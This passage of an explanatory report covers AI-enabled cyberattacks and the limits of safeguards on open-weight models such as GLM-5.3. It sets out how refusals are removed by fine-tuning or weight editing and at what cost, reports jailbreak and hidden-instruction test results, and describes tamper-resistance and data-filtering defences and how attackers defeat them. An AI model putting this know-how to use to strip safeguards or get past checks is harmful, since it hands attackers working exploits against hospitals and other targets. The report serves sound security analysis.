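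The authority would also gain a lot of power over honest owners. Anderson worried about this with Palladium, and the concern is greater when the machines run hospitals and power companies. A government could order a chip maker to stop renewing licences for a whole country, and a fault or break-in at the licensing service could shut down thousands of customers at once. With licensed chips, an order like the one that interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could also interrupt models that people run on their own hardware.

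### When the attacker doesn't own the machine

Attestation is more useful against an attacker who uses someone else's access. The activist GTG-50029, for example, relied on stolen API keys, which work from any computer. If a provider tied each customer's access to a private key inside that customer's own chips, a copied API key would not work on other machines. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar rule for office networks, in which a company admits only the laptops it owns, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The customer has to be willing to register its machines, but the rule blocks a thief using any other machine, whatever scaffold they have written. A thief who takes over a registered machine can still send requests from it, so the provider still needs monitoring.

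Attestation can also help when the attacker rents a server. A developer could let a cloud company run encrypted weights in a guarded data centre, where a customer would control the scaffold but couldn't attach anything to the server's memory. The customer would have to find a software flaw, which the developer and the chip maker can repair. The cloud company has to be trustworthy, and the arrangement then resembles an ordinary hosted model, including an account that somebody can close.

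Attestation mostly makes attacks more expensive for someone who owns the hardware. That may be enough to discourage an attacker who only wants to misuse a model once or twice and could more easily use another one, but it is unlikely to stop a well-funded group that wants the model's weights.

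## Safeguards inside downloadable weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so an attacker doesn't have to steal a key or tamper with a chip to get them. Unless the developer encrypts the weights and relies on attestation, they will run on any suitable machine. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, which the attacker can change.

### What the developer gives up

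Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer detect misuse, ban users, make anyone install a safer version or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such losses as permanent. It also credits open weights with giving users a model that no provider can alter or discontinue, and with letting researchers do safety work that requires access to the weights.

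An attacker who runs the model privately also controls parts of the process that a hosting provider would restrict. For example, Anthropic's API prevents customers from editing Claude's reasoning, but this attacker can edit anything the model produces.

An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning a finished model on chosen examples is one of the main attractions of open weights, because it lets a hospital or a software company adapt the model to its own work. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, as can editing the weights directly. Both methods work because safety training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves intact what it learned earlier.

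Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the refusals of the models they tested, though less than deliberate attacks did.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, illustrates how much trained refusals contribute before anyone alters them. Z.ai released it in June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then downloaded the weights and tested them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, a model four months older.

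CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each for a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

The result was very different when GLM-5.2 worked as an agent. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 never refused, in runs of up to 300 turns. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious.

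The agent test is closer to how attackers have used their own scaffolds, since attackers rarely state a criminal purpose. But a model that refused all exploit work would be less useful to security researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve such work for verified customers, which Z.ai can't do because anyone can download the weights.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the US models. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

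GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. CAISI hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office, and none of the 31 public attacks it tried succeeded. This resistance helps a company that runs the model as an assistant, but it doesn't restrain a malicious owner. It might even help an attacker, because the target couldn't easily disrupt the attacker's agent by planting instructions for it to find.

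CAISI tested only what people could get from GLM-5.2 through prompts, and it calls the results a lower bound on misuse because users can also remove the model's refusals. The model's fairly good resistance to jailbreaks therefore matters mainly for people who use the original version.

Assessments of the model's ability also differed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% on CAISI's full ExploitBench run, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, because building a working exploit is harder than finding a flaw.

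### GLM-5.3 and the price of removing refusals

Z.ai launched a stronger successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analysed the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks didn't succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

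This comparison mostly reflects who controls the model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic's API doesn't give customers. Claude's training might have held up no better if Anthropic had published the weights. The third technique, which uses only prompts, worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of attempts and failed against Claude, so access doesn't explain the whole gap.

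Anthropic also removed the refusals itself to measure the cost. According to Vonk, the work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Before the change, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and its performance on science questions didn't fall. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

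Either sum is trivial for an espionage agency and affordable for many criminals. Most attackers wouldn't have to pay, because they could download somebody else's work, as with DeCSS. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. The few remaining refusals would hardly slow an agent down. If the altered model refused 12% of requests at random, it would refuse the same request twice in a row only about 1.4% of the time.

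The harm that follows depends on what the unrestricted model can do. Anthropic, CAISI and Z.ai have each compared GLM-5.3 with US models on ExploitBench. Vonk reports the results from Anthropic and CAISI, and Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own.

| Tester | Method | GLM-5.3 | US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, counted per attempt | 12% (50 of 410) | Mythos Preview, 14% (56 of 410) |
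| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score, 100% |
| Z.ai | The developer's own test | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |

Anthropic found a difference small enough that it could be chance, but it compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced five months earlier. In the other two tests, GLM-5.3 was clearly behind the best US models, and CAISI puts the gap at about four months on a combined measure. In Z.ai's timed test, its model completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

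Even so, GLM-5.3 can build working attacks with little supervision. Vonk describes a session in which an Anthropic researcher had it examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

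Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own weights, so it gains if customers and governments come to distrust open models. Vonk also raises this objection. But CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, calls GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Other laboratories can also check the cost of removing refusals, because they can download the same model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can also benefit from the model's abilities.

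### Training a model to resist retraining

Ordinary safety training makes a model behave well as released. Some researchers have tried to make that behavior survive retraining by an attacker. The best-known early attempt is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

TAR builds simulated attacks into training. The software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and measures how much dangerous ability has come back. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats the process with other attacks. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

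average over attacks *a* of *L*<sub>safe</sub>(*a*(θ)) + λ*L*<sub>useful</sub>(θ)

Here *a*(θ) is the model after attack *a*. *L*<sub>safe</sub> is high if the attacked model shows dangerous ability, and *L*<sub>useful</sub> is high if the original model does badly at ordinary tasks. λ sets the balance between the two. Without *L*<sub>useful</sub>, training could succeed by producing a model useless for everything.

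Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. They ran more than two dozen fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. After most of the attacks, the model still did little better than guessing, whereas earlier defences usually failed. But restricting biological knowledge also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from about 67% to about 55%.

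TAR's results didn't hold up well when other researchers tested it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the attacks could defeat TAR and a similar defence. In some cases, they only had to repeat an original attack with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight methods for removing knowledge from finished models, including TAR, and found that attackers could undo leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

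TAR's main difficulty is that it averages over the attacks its designers thought of, while an attacker needs only one that works and can look for it after the weights are public. The tamper resistance also has to withstand every attack discovered later, because developers can't update downloaded weights the way a provider can update a classifier on its own server.

Tamper resistance could still be worthwhile if it made an attack expensive enough. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning cost almost nothing. If a future method raised the price from $4,400 to $1 million, it would exclude most criminals, though probably not governments. But the safeguard adds nothing if another developer publishes an equally capable model without it. Tamper resistance would therefore have to be in all the best open-weight models to have much effect, and a developer that accepted a 12-point loss in general knowledge would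 struggle to keep its model among them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to what it already knows, but if the knowledge isn't there, the attacker has to find it and train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and other institutions tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

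The researchers wanted to remove information useful for biological weapons from the training data without harming what the model learned about other subjects. They used a list of key terms to find documents that might be relevant, and a classifier then judged which of those to remove. Most documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the full collection.

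The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology and matched the unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the earlier methods in the comparison could withstand.

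This is much better evidence of durability than TAR has, but 300 million tokens is still a small amount of retraining, roughly 0.05% of the 550 billion or so tokens the models originally learned from. A well-funded attacker could afford far more computing. Collecting enough accurate text and recognizing which of it mattered would be harder, and a group with the expertise to do that would need the model's help less.

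O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This is a serious weakness when the attacker writes the scaffold. In the notation of the agent loop, the model's reply is *M*(*c*). Filtering removes knowledge from *M*, but the scaffold can supply it through *c* without any retraining, for example by searching a collection of papers and adding the relevant pages to the context.

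Some protection remains, because the attacker has to possess the documents and the scaffold has to find the right ones. A novice may not know what is missing, and some practical knowledge isn't written down. But a more capable model can probably fill more gaps by reasoning from what it is given, so the protection may weaken as models improve. Tests on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't settle whether it will.

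The researchers combined filtering with a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to produce nonsense when it starts on a dangerous subject. Circuit breaking made it harder to exploit documents in the prompt, while filtering gave better protection against fine-tuning. None of their combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and exploited documents in the prompt.

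Later work has tried to deal with imperfect filters. In 2025 Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's score above guessing on harmful questions by 33%. The model kept its useful abilities, but also much of the dangerous knowledge. A classifier filtering hundreds of billions of tokens will miss some documents, and larger models learn more from each document.

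*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that should tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. During training, documents labelled as dangerous change only a reserved part of the model's weights. Related documents that the labelling missed tend to affect the same part, which the developer deletes before release. In an experiment that removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did when a method applied after training had removed it. Like filtering, the technique does not protect against dangerous documents that a scaffold supplies later.

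### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Most experiments on filtering have dealt with biology, but most of the attackers in the public record wanted help with software. Filtering is likely to work less well against them.

Dangerous biological knowledge is comparatively narrow. Much of it concerns particular organisms and laboratory procedures, and it appears in a small share of the documents used to train a general model. A developer can remove those documents and still have a model that writes good programs and explains how vaccines work. This makes the model less useful to legitimate scientists in the field, but they are a small group and could get a fuller model through verified access.

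The skills needed to break into computers overlap heavily with those used in ordinary programming. To write an exploit, a model has to understand how a program uses memory, predict how it will behave with unusual input and correct its own code when something fails. Software engineers need the same abilities to find and fix bugs. A developer could remove malware and published exploits from the training data, but the model would still learn these skills from millions of harmless programs. Removing enough code to prevent that would ruin the model as a coding assistant.

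The specific facts are also easier to supply when the target is software. ExploitBench gives the model the flawed program and the patch, so the model doesn't need to have learned about the flaw in training. A real attacker's scaffold can often put the same material in the model's context, since companies publish patches and many targets run open-source software.

An agent can also learn from its failures during an attack. If an exploit crashes, the scaffold returns the error and the model tries again, hundreds of times if necessary. Mistakes in biology usually take much longer to discover, because someone has to do an experiment with real materials. A gap in the model's knowledge may therefore stop a novice working on biology but only force a hacking agent to make a few more attempts.

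Developers train coding models on text and also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. The reinforcement learning can build skills that the model did not learn from any document in its training data. Leaving exploit-writing out of those tasks would probably make the model somewhat worse at it, but practice at debugging difficult programs would still help the model attack software.

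## Release, hosting and computing power for open-weight models

An attacker can retrain a downloaded model, but first a developer has to publish it, a website has to distribute the files, and the attacker needs computers that can run them. Someone could intervene at each of these steps, though it gets harder with time because, once the model is released, the developer no longer controls every copy and nobody knows how many exist.

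### Testing and delay before release

A developer can let outsiders test a model before deciding whether to publish the weights. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, more than GLM-5.2, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

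That was reassuring about Kimi K3, but Z.ai announced the stronger GLM-5.3 only three weeks later, on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, customers could use GLM-5.3 only on Z.ai's servers, through a subscription or the API. Z.ai limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

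ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin and Venustech, helped test the model. The tests uncovered 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. ChinaTechNews classes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, but Axios reports that Z.ai considered more than 1,000 critical or high. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

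Two weeks is long enough to fix some flaws, but many organizations take longer to install a fix. The delay could help even less with the model's own safeguards, because other people published versions without refusals within days of the release. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. While it was still withholding the larger model, it also published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which can also write working exploits.

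Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Mythos Preview. Its restricted release in April came more than four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic could restrict access indefinitely, whereas Z.ai had announced from the start that its delay would end.

Testing before release also can't show what other people will later make from the weights. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai writes that cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. Another skilled laboratory could in principle have made a similar advance from the public GLM-5.2 weights, without asking Z.ai or anyone else to test the result.

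### Altered models on Hugging Face

Once the weights are public, a hosting platform can remove its own copies but not those that others have downloaded. The official GLM-5.3 page showed 410,074 downloads in a month. This isn't a count of people, since one user or automated system can download a model many times, but it suggests that many copies would remain after a removal.

Hugging Face also hosts versions that other people have altered. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May that the platform listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited to remove refusals. There were about 600 in 2024. For *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 in July using a slightly wider set of labels. The number of models is a poor measure of misuse because it can include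 small models, old ones and several versions of the same one.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model altered to remove its refusals doesn't necessarily break this rule, because its maker may have had other reasons for removing them. In early October, the platform took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. The same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Altered models from other uploaders also remained, including one whose creators said they had tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed only the first model.

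If the platform acts mainly on how uploaders describe their models, an uploader can keep a model online by rewriting the description. Testing what each model does would be fairer but much more work, and a legitimate security tool might fail the same test as a criminal one. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the software just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped show how such alterations work, said he felt "a bit torn".

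Hugging Face has had similar trouble with image tools. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading tools on the platform would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation. Better moderation would probably stop some casual misuse in both fields, because many people use whatever they find first. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made much the same point to Stokel-Walker, saying that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves but that distributing altered models to everyone goes further.

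### How much hardware a leading model needs

Downloading GLM-5.3 is much easier than running it well. The model has 753 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). If a model has *N* parameters and a computer stores each one in *b* bits, the weights take up

*N* × *b* / 8 bytes

People often reduce *b* to save memory, a technique called quantization, which usually costs some accuracy. The GLM-5.3 page links to 37 quantized versions.

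| Model | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (753 billion parameters) | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (320 billion parameters) | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |

GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. But different tokens use different parameters, so the computer normally has to keep all of them in memory. Longer conversations also take more memory, and an agent's conversations can be very long.

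An ordinary laptop can't hold this much, but a single server with eight AI processors, each with 141 GB of memory, can. Its 1,128 GB is enough for the 8-bit version and some long conversations. Anthropic paid about $2 per processor-hour to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. At that price, eight processors would cost $16 an hour, or just under $400 a day. This would deter a curious teenager, but not an espionage agency or a successful ransomware group.

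The software isn't an obstacle either. SemiAnalysis lists five publicly available packages that can run GLM-5.2. An attacker can also do without the hardware by paying a company that runs the model and charges by the token.

### What computing companies can check

A company that serves an open-weight model through an API receives the prompts and produces the replies, so it could run classifiers, store conversations and ban accounts, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. But many companies can serve the same weights. An attacker banned by Anthropic may have to settle for a less capable model, while one banned by a company serving GLM-5.3 can keep using it through another company. One company's strict checks therefore mostly protect that company, unless its competitors are equally strict.

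Some companies advertise their models' lack of restrictions. The startup Abliteration launched a model based on GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. It promotes the model for offensive security work that other models refuse. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the startup hadn't yet introduced robust identity verification. It also reports that some security firms find uncensored models useful for advanced testing. The service offers roughly the same capabilities as OpenAI's Daybreak Red but has no comparable identity check.

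A company that only rents out servers knows less. It has the customer's payment details and login addresses, and it can measure how much data enters and leaves and how heavily the customer uses the processors, though processor use reveals little about the customer's purpose. It doesn't normally read the prompts, and a trusted execution environment can make them even harder to read.

Network traffic can reveal more. If the attacker runs the scaffold on the rented server, the hosting company may notice the server scanning other networks, or a victim may complain. But the attacker can run the scaffold elsewhere and use the rented server only for the model. The company would then see little more than encrypted traffic.

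Identity checks could make it harder for an attacker to return after a complaint. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large AI training runs. It had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The reporting requirement would have missed most of this misuse because it covered training large models, and an attacker only needs to run one. Identity checks would help investigators more, though criminals can rent through a front company or break into an honest customer's account. An attacker with their own server would face no check unless the chips themselves enforced rules, as some researchers have proposed.

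### Licences and the EU AI Act

A developer can set conditions in the licence it publishes with the weights. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash use the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the material for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. Other licences, such as those Meta wrote for its Llama models, forbid a list of harmful activities. Such terms have more force against a company that sells an altered model than against a criminal who runs one in private.

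The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on model developers. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless their models pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from August 2026. The Act also covers foreign developers who put a model on the EU market. It doesn't require companies that rent out servers to identify their customers.

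The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, a model with 40 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens:

10<sup>25</sup> / (6 × 40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 4.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>

A model built like GLM-5.3 could therefore be very capable yet fall below the threshold. The Commission can still designate it based on its abilities or reach, but someone has to make that judgement first, and the weights may be public by then.

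The testing duties are more useful before release than after it. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and a developer with European customers has good reason to comply, but a recall can't remove copies on private machines. The rules also do little about people who remove a model's refusals. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training computation. Anthropic's 2,200 processor-hours of work on GLM-5.3 would be far below that threshold.

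The US has relied on voluntary arrangements. The White House's framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### How long hosted models stay ahead

Controls on hosted models restrict access to a capability only until someone releases an open-weight model that also has it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this delay at four to seven months. For each open-weight model, AISI found a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

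AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

The second was a set of simulated networks. In one of them, a model had to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best closed models even when it came out.

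AISI gives the network results less weight because it had only a few networks. The results also don't distinguish between a model that stalls because it can't carry out a particular attack and one that stalls because it loses track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so neither test measures success against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

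Other estimates of the gap are similar. A study by Lyptus Research puts it at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, compared with CAISI's estimate of about four. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

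AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its own results suggest that open-weight models are catching up. Barry's higher figure for a newer model is a reason to be cautious about that trend, although the two used different tests. A gap of four to seven months seems reasonable, but only as a planning assumption, since one unusually good open or closed model could change it.

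The closed models have also improved a lot since. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI has built. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stayed the same, open-weight models could beat it by about mid-2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

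### For and against publishing the weights

The main argument for restricting open weights is that publication can't be undone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it benefits if people believe this, but the security researcher Joshua Saxe reached a similar conclusion about the weaker GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expects criminals with private models to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

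So far there is little public evidence of great harm. By 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and attacks that use a privately run model are hard to trace to it.

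The benefits to defenders are easier to document. Defenders can keep their data in-house, as Hugging Face's responders did, and nobody can withdraw the model. The US order that interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wouldn't have switched off a model running on a company's own machines. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both solved every time. That difference could determine how much of its software a small security team can afford to check.

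Hugging Face's Clem Delangue argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are right about some defenders. A large software company can check its code with a new model and send automatic updates to its users within days. But a hospital may depend on an old medical scanner that the manufacturer no longer supports, and a model that is better at finding the scanner's flaws doesn't help if nobody can fix them.

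By contrast, an article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends putting more effort into securing computer systems. The argument is persuasive about the long run because open-weight models have followed closed ones so quickly. But it isn't a reason to stop trying to delay access in the meantime, because securing those systems takes time and a few extra months could be valuable.

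### What defenders can do with the interval

The interval helps only if defenders finish their repairs before it ends. Suppose open-weight models trail by *L* months. Defenders with early access to a closed model take *f* months to find a flaw, the software's maker takes *r* months to release a fix, and users take *i* months to install it. They are ahead of attackers who rely on open weights if

*f* + *r* + *i* < *L*

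If finding a flaw takes one month and each of the other two steps takes two months, the total is five months. That is fast enough for a seven-month gap but not for a four-month one. Better models mostly shorten the first step, so organizations that already know about more flaws than they can repair would gain more from shortening the other two.

Attackers can learn where a flaw was from the code that fixes it, which open-source projects often publish before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. Users can install updates automatically, since waiting a few weeks to see whether an update causes problems is more dangerous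 than it used to be.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 1 December, after the AISI result. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organization. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the NCSC's practical advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Few organizations can test and install every fix that quickly. Disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online is often easier, and it also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.
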